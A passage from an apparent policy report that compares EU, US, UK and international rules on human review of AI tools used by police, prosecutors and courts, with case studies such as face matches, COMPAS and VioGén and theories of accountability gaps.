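Adding a token factor or a nominal human check is not enough to avoid the ban on predictions based "solely" on profiling. The Commission requires any additional elements in a prediction to be substantial. The Dutch data protection authority, cited by the Future of Privacy Forum, holds that human intervention must contribute meaningfully to a decision rather than be symbolic. *SCHUFA* shows that the Court of Justice will look at what actually determined a decision, not just who was formally responsible for it. Removing "solely" would ban every prediction that used a profile at all, which could stop police from using even a well-tested tool to protect victims of domestic violence.

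This is a good answer to the legal criticism, but a suspect still has to prove that the review was token. The Law Enforcement Directive helps a little, because Article 25 requires police systems to log who consulted personal data and when. In the invented case, the logs should show that the officer never opened the file. If the officer had opened it and signed without reading, the log entry could look the same as a careful reviewer's.

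## Proposed duties to verify in the United States, the United Kingdom and international bodies

Outside the European Union, several texts also try to describe how a person should check a computer's output before relying on it. The most detailed are advisory, so police and courts can ignore them. The United Kingdom has a binding law, but it does not specify most of what a reviewer must do.

### An American definition of meaningful oversight

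The Council on Criminal Justice, an American think tank, set up a task force on AI in 2025. Nathan Hecht, a former chief justice of the Texas Supreme Court, chairs the task force, whose members include police executives, AI developers, civil rights advocates and people who have been in prison. The council's *Principles for the Use of AI in Criminal Justice* (2025) call for trained operators, clear chains of responsibility and procedures for redressing harm. They also acknowledge that AI may work too fast, and on too large a scale, for people to monitor every decision.

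The Council on Criminal Justice's *AI User Decision Framework* (2026) turns these principles into instructions for agencies. It defines meaningful human oversight as review with access to information, sufficient time, training, authority to override, documentation and accountability. Including time is useful because the EU's AI Act doesn't expressly require sufficient time for review.

Under the framework, an agency first asks whether it should use a system. The framework prohibits systems that make decisions about liberty with no possibility of substantial human review, unless the agency can fix the problem. The agency then classes the remaining systems as low or substantial risk. Anything that influences a stop, an arrest, bail, a charge or a sentence is likely to be substantial risk, even if an official makes the final decision. COMPAS, plate-reader alerts and face matches would all qualify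 as substantial risk.

For every system, the operator should see the relevant information behind each recommendation and be able to override it. The agency should record each override with the operator's reason, and publish how often operators override the system and why. For substantial-risk systems, the agency should also keep a full audit trail and let people challenge decisions, present new information and learn how AI was used in their case.

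One weakness of these duties is that a detective could meet the first requirement just by looking at the two photos behind a face match. Those photos are the information behind the recommendation, not independent evidence. Detroit's settlement is stricter.

The other weakness is that operators have to explain an override but not a decision to follow the system, so a tired officer can save time by agreeing. Asking for a short reason in both cases would remove the incentive to agree. The recorded reasons would also help an agency look for outputs that officers accepted but should have rejected.

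None of this is binding. The Council on Criminal Justice tells users to adapt the framework to their own capacity and limitations. That is sensible for a small police department, but a reluctant one could use it as an excuse to do less. Stanford Law School's *AI in Criminal Justice* examines how Congress, the executive branch, and state and local governments could carry out the task force's recommendations. It appeared in March 2026, a week after the White House called for federal policy to override state AI laws. Whether such a policy would affect state rules for police depends on what Congress passes.

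### Applying the framework to a police report

The Council on Criminal Justice's *Critical Case Studies* (2026), which the task force published in September, presents three hypothetical cases: AI that drafts police reports, public defenders' use of general-purpose AI, and tools that classify people in state prisons. The cases are meant to show how an agency might reason, not to approve or reject a product.

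The police case concerns software that drafts an incident report from body-camera audio and an officer's other inputs. The draft isn't a risk score, but prosecutors and judges may rely on the final report. A hypothetical department could apply the framework as follows.

The department first states the problem that officers spend two hours of each shift writing reports. It then has to say how much time the software should save and why a shorter form or more clerks wouldn't work as well. The software doesn't decide anyone's liberty, so it passes the screen for prohibited uses. But a report can influence a charge, so the department should class the software as substantial risk, even if the vendor describes it as a paperwork tool.

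The department next estimates the benefit. If the only evidence is the vendor's own figures, the opportunity is low, and under the framework the department should generally avoid the system. If independent research or a pilot shows a real improvement, the department can proceed with the full set of safeguards, including independent validation, a pilot of at least six months and written approval from the head of the department.

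Suppose an officer gets a draft that says a driver "refused to leave the car", but on the recording the driver says the seat belt is stuck. An officer who reads only the draft might sign it. Showing a transcript next to the draft would help, but software probably made the transcript too, and it could have missed the words about the seat belt. The officer needs to be able to play the recording, and must add what the microphone couldn't pick up, such as the driver tugging at the belt.

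The officer's memory is a second source of evidence, but a fluent draft could influence it. In the experiments, volunteers who had given their own judgement first did better when the AI's answer was wrong. The department could therefore have officers note the main facts before they see the draft, though the framework doesn't require this.

If prosecutors charge the driver with obstructing the officer, the defence will want to know which words came from the software. The framework's audit trail would be most useful if it included the original draft, because a lawyer could then compare it with the signed report and the recording to see whether the officer had corrected anything.

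The same reasoning applies to a chatbot that nobody formally bought for police or court work. The Council on Criminal Justice warns that lawyers or officials who file AI-written text in court without properly checking it have let a machine make a professional judgement for them. It recommends that staff record what they used AI for, what was reviewed and by whom.

### What remains of the federal rules

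The U.S. Department of Justice wrote its December 2024 report under Executive Order 14110, President Biden's order on AI, which President Trump revoked on 20 January 2025. The report offered only best practices, so police and courts can still use it as advice.

The U.S. Department of Justice's report used a definition under which no system is too simple to count as AI, and that definition is still worth copying. It would cover a points score like the PSA, which the EU's AI Act might not. The task force also includes simple tools in its principles, but asks for greater oversight of complex ones because they are harder to audit. That is reasonable for checking a method, but a simple tool can need just as much care when checking a person's score, because anyone can add up the points correctly and still get the wrong answer from a false arrest record.

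The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House budget office, issues binding instructions to federal agencies. In April 2025 it replaced the Biden administration's main AI memo with M-25-21. The new memo has stricter rules for "high-impact" AI than for other AI. AI is high-impact when its output is a principal basis for a decision with a legal or similarly significant effect on someone's rights or safety. Many law enforcement uses are presumed to be high-impact, including identifying suspects, tracking vehicles with plate readers and assessing individuals' risk.

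Agencies had a year to adopt minimum practices for these systems. They must test a system before using it, assess its impact, monitor it and train the people who operate it. They must also provide suitable human oversight and, when appropriate, give affected people a timely human review and a chance to appeal. The memo doesn't specify what evidence an operator must look at or require a written reason for following an output. It also dropped the Biden memo's requirement to notify people when AI led to an adverse decision about them.

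An agency's chief AI officer can waive a minimum practice for a particular system only after finding in writing that following it would increase risks to safety or rights overall, or would unacceptably impede critical operations. The agency must report the waiver to OMB and publish a summary. Both grounds are defensible, but the second is broad. An immigration agency could argue that checking each face match against other records would impede street operations, and its own chief AI officer would judge that argument.

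M-25-21 is policy rather than law, so a driver can't sue the Border Patrol just for breaking it. It also doesn't cover national security systems or bind state and local police, who handle most American criminal cases. A sheriff's deputy who acts on a federal tip may therefore have no comparable duty to check it.

Warren and colleagues propose that when AI informs a judge's or prosecutor's decision, the court should disclose this in its findings and defence lawyers should have full access to the tool and its reasoning. In the Loomis case, the defence would have seen how COMPAS turned the answers into scores. Defendants would get less from proposed Rule 707, which wouldn't require this because it concerns whether machine evidence is reliable enough for a federal court to admit.

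### The UK's "meaningful human involvement"

The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 rewrote the rules in the Data Protection Act 2018 on automated decisions by UK police, with effect from 5 February 2026. Under the new rules, a decision is based solely on automated processing if there was "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Anyone applying this test must consider, among other things, how far the decision relied on profiling.

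The Act doesn't list what makes involvement meaningful. A reviewer who can't change the result, or who signs without reading, presumably isn't meaningfully involved. But the Act doesn't specify which records a reviewer must open or how long a review should take. Ministers can make regulations on which kinds of involvement count, so a future government could make the test stricter or looser without a new Act.

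Failing the test now has milder consequences. Under the old rules, police could take a solely automated decision with a significant adverse effect only if the law required or authorised it. Now they generally can if they have safeguards that give the person information about the decision and let them make representations, contest it and obtain human intervention. If the decision uses sensitive data, such as health data or biometric data that identifies someone, police still need the person's explicit consent or a legal basis for automating it.

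Suppose an English force gave the burglary suspect from the EU example the same order to report every day, and an officer again signed it unread. The suspect could argue that the decision was solely automated. That would no longer be enough to make it unlawful, but it would entitle him to the safeguards. If the officer had instead skimmed the file and missed the note about the suspect's brother, the involvement might count as meaningful, and the suspect wouldn't get the safeguards. The Act would then protect him less than if the officer had read nothing, though he could still challenge the order in other ways.

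Police can also delay the human review. They don't have to provide the safeguards if an exemption is needed, for example, to avoid obstructing an investigation or prejudicing the prevention or detection of crime, or to protect public or national security. They must then reconsider the decision as soon as reasonably practicable, with meaningful human involvement.

The exemption makes sense if telling a suspect about an automated decision would warn them that police are watching. The duty to reconsider also requires a person to look at the decision even though the suspect doesn't know to ask. But the need for secrecy doesn't explain why an officer couldn't have checked the output beforehand, and the exemption isn't limited to emergencies. The Act also sets no deadline in hours for reconsidering the decision, which matters if the suspect is in custody.

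### Treaties and guidance for courts and prosecutors

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU, wrote the Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence, a treaty that the UK and the United States signed in September 2024. It binds only countries that ratify it, and only once enough have done so. Those countries must make sure that people can get enough information to contest decisions "made or substantially informed by" an AI system that significantly affects human rights.

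"Substantially informed" is a better test than "solely" for most cases in which officials use scores. It could cover a judge who reads a risk score, considers other evidence and still gives the score a lot of weight. However, the treaty places the duties on governments, which can choose how to meet them, and it doesn't require an officer to open a case file.

The organisation's Parliamentary Assembly, made up of members of national parliaments, took up policing earlier. Cilevičs (2020), in *Justice by algorithm*, a report for the Assembly's legal affairs committee, proposed a non-binding resolution. It warns that time pressure, lack of resources and reluctance to disagree with a system may lead police and judges to abdicate their responsibilities. It asks governments to ensure that users and affected people can get an explanation of how a system reaches its decisions, and that courts can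 review its use.

Cilevičs also warns that agencies may rely on one another's outputs in sequence, a risk that rules about a single reviewer miss. This happened to Kimberlee Williams, who faced charges in three counties because of one face search. Each detective could have believed that someone else had checked it. To address this risk, the draft resolution proposes a public-sector register of AI systems, which would help governments see where systems overlap. But the second county's detective wouldn't have learned from the register that the "recognition" came from software. To make that clear, the output needs a label that stays with it from one agency to the next.

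UNESCO, the United Nations agency for education, science and culture, published guidelines in 2025 for the use of AI in courts and tribunals. The guidelines are advisory and leave responsibility for a decision with the judge. *Artificial Intelligence in Public Prosecution* (Pizarro Zúñiga, 2026), published by the Chile-based Justice Studies Center of the Americas, adapts for prosecutors the principles in UNESCO's and other work on courts.

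Under these principles, AI may never replace a prosecutor's decision to charge someone, request measures such as pretrial detention or negotiate an alternative to trial. People must always review the output and correct it when appropriate. The prosecutor's office must record at least the input data, the model version, the output, the human review and the final decision.

This is the best record-keeping rule of the group because it applies whether or not the prosecutor agreed with the system. The model version is easy to overlook. If a company updates its software between an arrest and a trial, an expert who reruns the same data may get a different answer and, without a record of the version, have no way of knowing why. With Cybercheck, such a record would have given defence experts a starting point, though they would still have needed the company's method.

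Pizarro Zúñiga also wants prosecutors to give equal weight to evidence of guilt and innocence when they use AI in an investigation. This proposal comes closer to asking for real verification than those in the other texts, because a prosecutor who looks for evidence of innocence has to look beyond the AI's output. People affected by the decision should promptly learn that AI played a role, as far as due process, security and the confidentiality of the investigation allow.

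### Is there time to check?

The obvious objection to these duties is that they slow down urgent work. Where bail hearings are as short as Dane County's, two more minutes on each of 30 cases would add an hour to the afternoon and keep someone in jail an hour longer. In a kidnapping or domestic violence case, a delay could lead to someone's death.

The texts limit the duty to verify mostly through exceptions. The OMB memo allows waivers, and the UK Act lets police reconsider some decisions afterwards. The Council on Criminal Justice has agencies state in advance whether review must come before action or can follow it. It also reserves the heaviest duties for substantial-risk systems, so a tool that schedules hearings needs less scrutiny than one that influences bail.

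Cilevičs and Pizarro Zúñiga offer a reply to the objection. Both treat heavy workloads as a source of risk, Cilevičs because hurried officials defer to the system and Pizarro Zúñiga because hurried institutions adopt quick solutions without assessing them properly. If they are right, the officials with the least time to check an output are also the most likely to accept a wrong one.

In the UK, the 2025 Act removed a duty on police to log their justification each time they consult or disclose personal data, which the government said would help save 1.5 million hours of police time a year. The systems still log who looked at the data and when. A typed justification was probably weak evidence of careful review, but without it there is less evidence to assess a suspect's claim that the review was token.

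How easily an action can be undone is a better test of whether review can wait. If police send a patrol past a woman's house tonight because of a high score, an officer can check the score tomorrow, and a mistake will do little harm. A review the next day may be too late when armed police respond to an alert about a student. The detectives who sought the warrant for Williams did not need to act immediately.

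The table compares what the main texts require of the person reviewing an output. "Not specified" means the text has no express requirement, though other laws may have one.

| Text and status | See the underlying evidence? | Record reasons? | Power to reject? | Tell the defence? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US task force framework (advice) | The information behind the recommendation | For overrides | Yes | Access to information about AI's role, for substantial-risk systems |
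| OMB memo M-25-21 (binding policy for federal agencies) | Not specified | Not specified | Human oversight and intervention required | Not specified; human review and appeal when appropriate |
| UK Data (Use and Access) Act (law) | Not specified | Not specified | Implied by "meaningful" | The affected person, if the decision was solely automated and no exemption applies |
| Council of Europe convention (binding once in force, on countries that ratify) | Not specified | Governments must have relevant information about the system documented | Not specified | Enough information to contest the decision, where appropriate |
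| Council of Europe Assembly draft (advice) | An explanation of how the system decides | Not specified | Not specified | An explanation for those affected |
| Principles for prosecutors in the Americas (advice) | Must review the output; inputs kept on record | The review and the final decision | Yes | Yes, within limits of confidentiality and security |

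## Who checked, who could object and who answered: the cases compared

Rules on human oversight assume that someone can check the output. The table shows who could do so in each case described so far, what information they had, and who suffered if the output was wrong.

| System | Decision it steered | Who was meant to check | What they had | Was the affected person told? | Who bore the cost of a mistake |
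|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS (Loomis) | Prison or probation | Sentencing judge | Scores and answers, but not the weights | Yes, but not how the score worked | The defendant |
| PSA (Dane County) | Bail | Court commissioner | Scores, criminal history, police account, both lawyers' arguments | Their lawyer saw the printout | Defendants given needless cash bail; the public after a wrong release |
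| VioGén | Police protection | Police officer | The woman's account and any other evidence police gathered | Not always; police must now explain the level | The woman; in one case also the state, which lost in court |
| Chicago's list | Visits, investigations, tougher charges | Officers and commanders | A score that some of them misunderstood | Some, through visits | People on the list |
| HART (Durham) | Prosecution or an alternative | Custody officer | Forecast, plus records from outside Durham | Unclear | Suspects wrongly rated high; victims of those wrongly rated low |
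| Bristol's child exploitation scores | Which children got attention | Police and council staff | Scores and their own case knowledge | Families had little way of finding out | Children the models missed |
| Travel-pattern tips | Traffic stops | Officer making the stop | Often only a tip | Usually not | Drivers; in Schott's case also the county |
| Face match (Kimberlee Williams) | Arrest | Detectives, then a magistrate | Photos and an old arrest record; the magistrate didn't know about the search | Not for years | Williams, who spent six months in jail |
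| ELITE | Where to make immigration arrests | Immigration officers | An address score, without the data behind it | Unclear | People living at the address |
| VeriPol | Which robbery victims to question as suspects | Investigating officer | The report and its score | Unclear | Honest victims |
| Cybercheck | Murder prosecutions | Prosecutors, judges and juries | Conclusions without the source records | Yes, but not how it worked | Defendants |

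In every row of the table, the harm fell mainly on people who had no part in choosing the software. The PSA was the easiest to check, because its weights were public, the commissioner had other evidence, and a defence lawyer could object on the spot. The evidence on over-reliance is also most reassuring for the PSA, perhaps partly because researchers have studied it most carefully.

### Four accountability gaps

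An accountability gap is a harm that no person or body has to explain, correct or pay for. The cases contain four kinds:

- **Hidden output:** the affected person or the court doesn't know that software was involved.
- **Irreproducible output:** they know, but nobody independent can recalculate the result.
- **Unequipped reviewer:** the person meant to check lacks the time or information to do it.
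- **Split responsibility:** the vendor, the agency and the officer can each point to another.

Travel-pattern tips are usually hidden, as was the face search that led to Williams. Disclosure would fix that, but it wouldn't have been enough for Loomis or the Cybercheck defendants, who knew about the software and still couldn't test it. In *Private Accountability in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, Katyal argues that courts too often deny defendants the source code behind the evidence against them. She doesn't expect governments to solve this soon, so she proposes codes of conduct, impact statements and protection for whistleblowers inside companies. A whistleblower could tell a court what a secret program's results are based on when its owner refuses to. But somebody has to be willing to come forward, and a whistleblower might not have helped in Bristol, because the reviewers couldn't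 find the code at all.

A VioGén officer responsible for more than 100 women isn't equipped to review the output. Neither was the magistrate in Williams's case, who couldn't question a face search that the application didn't mention. The detectives were equipped, because they had plenty of time to find out where she had been. Their failure to check was an ordinary failure of police work, which more training or a clearer screen might not have prevented.

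It was hard to hold anyone responsible because so many people were involved, from the stranger who ran the search to the two other counties that copied the result, and each could say that someone else had identified her.

### Suing an officer, a county or a federal agent

An American whose rights a local officer has violated can sue under Section 1983, a federal civil rights law. The officer can then claim qualified immunity from damages. To overcome it, the person suing usually needs earlier court decisions that made clear this kind of conduct was unlawful.

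That is a problem with new software, because few earlier decisions deal with it. In *Pearson v. Callahan* (2009), the U.S. Supreme Court also let judges dismiss a claim because the law was unclear, without deciding whether the officer had broken the law. The next person with the same complaint may then have it dismissed for the same reason.

The judge in Osorio's case avoided this by treating an arrest on an uncorroborated face match as a violation of an established rule. This makes sense because police needed probable cause long before they had face searches. The argument is harder to make for a driver whom police stopped for an unusual driving pattern, because courts have accepted some patterns and rejected others.

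A warrant gives the officer further protection. The Supreme Court held in *Messerschmidt v. Millender* (2012) that a magistrate's approval is strong but not conclusive evidence that an officer acted reasonably. The approval is weaker evidence if the officer left out a fact that would have made the magistrate hesitate.

Counties and cities can't claim qualified immunity, but under *Monell v. Department of Social Services* (1978), the person suing them has to prove a policy or custom. If the complaint is about poor training, proving this usually requires evidence of earlier, similar violations that should have warned the county. A driver who knows only about their own stop will struggle to find that evidence, especially if police reports leave out the tips. Schott's lawyers proved a policy or custom, but Schott had a dashcam and a non-profit law firm, which few drivers have.

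Together, these two rules can mean that nobody pays damages. A court may find that the officer is immune because the law was unclear, and that the county isn't liable because it had no policy of doing what the officer did. A written warning that a face match is only a lead can help the county, because its lawyers can say that the officer ignored it. The person suing would then need to show that officers customarily ignored the warning.

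Federal agents are even harder to sue, because Section 1983 generally covers people acting under state law. In *Egbert v. Boule* (2022), the Supreme Court refused to let an innkeeper seek damages from a Border Patrol agent for alleged excessive force. A driver may therefore be able to sue the deputy who made a stop but not the federal agent who asked for it. Some claims against the federal government itself are still possible. Judges have absolute immunity from damages for their judicial decisions, so Loomis's only realistic remedy was to appeal.

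### Does the nearest human take the blame?

The law often protects the officer closest to a mistake, but the public can still blame that officer. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, compares the operator of an automated system to the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash. The operator takes the blame for a system they barely controlled, and the technology's reputation stays intact.

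One of Elish's examples is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. Operators shut off pumps that were cooling the reactor, and early news reports blamed human error. But the control room had no direct gauge for the water level in a crucial tank, and managers had put up with faulty filters for weeks. The operators did make the accident worse, but they were acting on misleading information.

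After Detroit police wrongly arrested Robert Williams, the three companies behind the face search blamed the investigators, according to Green (2021) in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*. The police chief also blamed them, calling their work "a horrible investigation", and the department disciplined a detective and a commanding officer. Yet the same chief had said that the software would nearly always be wrong if police used it alone, and the department's leaders had chosen to use it.

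Elish's theory only partly fits the Detroit case. The investigators could have looked for other evidence, and they weren't reading a faulty gauge during an emergency. It seems fair to blame them for the poor investigation and their chief for giving them an unreliable tool without strict rules. The theory fits better when an officer has to act within minutes on an alert that a student has a gun.

Elish also gives the Therac-25 as a counterexample. This radiation machine gave patients massive overdoses in the 1980s while its screen showed that it had delivered no dose. The technicians couldn't have known, and blame went to the software and its manufacturer. This suggests that a formal power to overrule a system makes an operator easier to blame, whether or not they could realistically have used it.

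Companies have an interest in giving operators that power. The ACLU says that Axon, which sells software that drafts police reports, leaves the burden on officers if the draft is wrong. Axon offers a setting that inserts nonsense into drafts to make officers read them, but the ACLU says police often don't use such safeguards. Even with the setting on, an officer could delete the nonsense and still miss a false sentence that sounds plausible.

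Elish writes about public perceptions of blame, not legal liability, so the immunity rules don't refute the theory, but they do limit what it explains here. In most of these cases the suspect, the driver or the victim bore the consequences, rather than the operator.

### Can people do the oversight?

Green examined 41 laws, guidance documents and other policies from around the world that call for human oversight of government algorithms. Some restrict fully automated decisions, some stress the official's discretion, and some require "meaningful" human input. Green argues that all three approaches share two flaws.

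People mostly can't do the checking that the policies ask of them. Police in London, for example, judged matches from a live face recognition system to be correct three times as often as they actually were. Training reduces automation bias but doesn't eliminate it. Explanations can make people trust a wrong recommendation more, and when people override an algorithm, they often make the decision worse.

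This leads to the second flaw, which is that officials may approve a tool they would otherwise reject because they believe a human will catch its errors. Green's example is *Loomis*, in which the Wisconsin Supreme Court had doubts about COMPAS but relied on judges' discretion to deal with them. The court also accepted the score partly because it hadn't changed the sentence. Green points out that a score is useful only if it changes some decisions, in which case it needs a better safeguard than the judge's discretion.

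The cases support Green's second criticism more than the first. Bristol's council defended its scores by saying they never replaced professional judgement, and later found the models unfit for use. But researchers found no clear sign that the PSA alone would have done better than Dane County's commissioners, and the reviewers of European passenger data rejected most of the software's hits. The commissioners and reviewers had other information and a real power to disagree. So people can provide useful oversight in some conditions, but a policy doesn't create those conditions just by requiring oversight.

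Green's alternative is to make agencies prove their case before they use a tool. An agency would have to publish a report showing that:

- the use is acceptable in principle;
- the tool is accurate, fair and open enough for the stakes;
- people make better decisions with it than without it.

Developers would show the last of these by testing the tool on volunteers and then on practitioners in a laboratory. The public or an elected body would have to approve the report, and the agency would keep monitoring how staff used the tool. Green's model for local approval is Cambridge, Massachusetts, where city departments need the council's permission to use surveillance technology.

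This would have stopped, or at least delayed, several of the systems in the table. Chicago had no evaluation of most versions of its list, Cybercheck's owner wouldn't release its software, and VeriPol's pilot had no comparison group. Dane County would have had to wait for the results of its trial.

VioGén is harder to test, because a trial on real victims would be unethical. But Spain could give old case files to two groups of officers, one with the scores and one without, and see which group better identified the women who were attacked again. That would meet much of Green's standard without putting anyone at risk.

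Even under the proposal, an agency could prove that a tool improves decisions on average and still arrest the wrong person because of a false record. Approval before use validates the tool, so someone would still need to verify each output.

### Reasons and understanding

The idea of "meaningful human control" comes from the debate over autonomous weapons. Veluwenkamp (2022) explains in *Reasons for Meaningful Human Control* that it is meant to prevent responsibility gaps, in which no moral agent is responsible for what a system does. The philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven proposed two conditions for it, which they call tracking and tracing.

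Tracking means that the system responds to the human reasons that matter in the situation. One program that lacked it seemed to tell wolves from huskies but was really detecting snow in the background. It gave the right answers until someone showed it a husky in the snow.

Durham's HART and Chicago's list both had a version of this problem. HART gave a false rumour in police intelligence as much weight as a confirmed sighting. Chicago's list used a single score that couldn't distinguish likely gunmen from likely victims, though police have different reasons to visit each.

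Tracing means that at least one person involved in designing or using the system both understands what it can do and accepts that others may hold them responsible for its effects. Tracing can fail if the programmers know the system's limits but leave responsibility to the users, who accept it but overestimate the system.

The ELITE testimony suggests a similar gap. The officer used the address scores but, by Laperruque's account, didn't know what data they came from. If the developers knew the data's weaknesses but thought checking was ICE's job, then nobody both knew the weaknesses and considered themselves responsible for checking.

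People can also be responsible for harm because of an earlier choice. A drunk driver may be too impaired to avoid a crash but is still responsible because he chose to drink. By the same reasoning, a police chief who gives officers a face search tool without training or rules shares responsibility for a bad arrest years later. This explains what happened in Detroit better than blaming only the investigators does.

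But a system can pass Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's tracing test and still leave a defendant with no answers, because the test identifies who ought to answer without providing a way to make that person do it. Adam Mosher presumably understands Cybercheck and knows that people hold him responsible for it, but he wouldn't give the software to the Ohio defendants' experts.

### Cognitive surrender

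Vagle (2026), in *AI Agnotology, Cognitive Surrender, and Policing Accountability*, argues that police can use AI as an "accountability sink", a way to avoid responsibility, sometimes without meaning to. "Agnotology" is the study of how people produce ignorance. "Cognitive surrender", a term from the researchers Steven Shaw and Gideon Nave, means accepting a system's output with little scrutiny instead of using one's own judgement. On Vagle's account, an AI system gives police one confident answer without showing how it was produced, so they stop looking for other evidence and can't explain afterwards how a mistake happened.

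Vagle's main example, the arrest of Angela Lipps, doesn't fit the theory closely. Police could have discovered the mistake without seeing inside the software, because her bank records showed she was in Tennessee. Vagle attributes the face search to West Fargo police in one place and to Fargo police in another. The difference matters because one department ran the search and the other relied on it, and this split in responsibility explains at least part of what went wrong.

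Some of Vagle's evidence concerns chatbots, which can flatter users and seem to understand them. This evidence may become important as more police use chatbots to write reports or answer legal questions, but it has little bearing on a list of similar faces. In Kimberlee Williams's case, the detective wrote that he needed a separate verification, so he hadn't surrendered his judgement, at least at that point, though apparently nobody then made the check.

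Vagle also suggests that relying on AI in good faith can shield police departments, which is too broad a statement of American law. Good faith may help an officer claim immunity, but it doesn't protect a city whose own policy caused the violation.

### People make mistakes without software too

None of these theories shows that officials would decide better without the tools. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi review a large body of research on unaided judges, much of which finds faults in their decisions. In experiments, irrelevant numbers influence judges, and judges neglect base rates. Asylum decisions vary greatly between judges, even when courts assign the cases at random. Judges say they weigh many factors when setting bail, but in one experiment a rule using only two factors best predicted the decisions of about three-quarters of the participants.

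A person's judgement is also hard to audit. Researchers can run a risk score on 1,000 old cases, change one fact in each and see whether the score changes. They can't test a judge this way, and the judge may not know which facts affected the decision. If a court stopped using a biased score, the bias might remain in its decisions and become harder to find. Mann argues in *Automation* that adding a "human in the loop" doesn't remove bias, because people's decisions can be biased with or without the technology.

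There is some evidence that risk tools help. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi cite a review of 22 observational studies, which found small reductions in both incarceration and reoffending. However, more than half of the studies had a serious risk of bias, and the better-designed Dane County trial found no clear benefit.

This is a strong argument against simply abolishing bail scores, because a commissioner without a score still has to decide about the same defendant, and may decide badly. The argument is weaker for face searches and travel flags, because those tools also determine whom the police consider in the first place. Without the face search, Maryland detectives would have had no obvious reason to suspect a woman in Oklahoma, and would have been very unlikely to make this kind of mistake. But without face searches, police would also lose correct leads, so the harm to her doesn't settle whether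 they should use them.

Whether a tool is easier to audit than a person also depends on access. A public score like the PSA is easier to test than a judge's intuition, but Cybercheck was harder to test than an eyewitness, because a defence lawyer could at least have asked an eyewitness where they were standing and what they saw.
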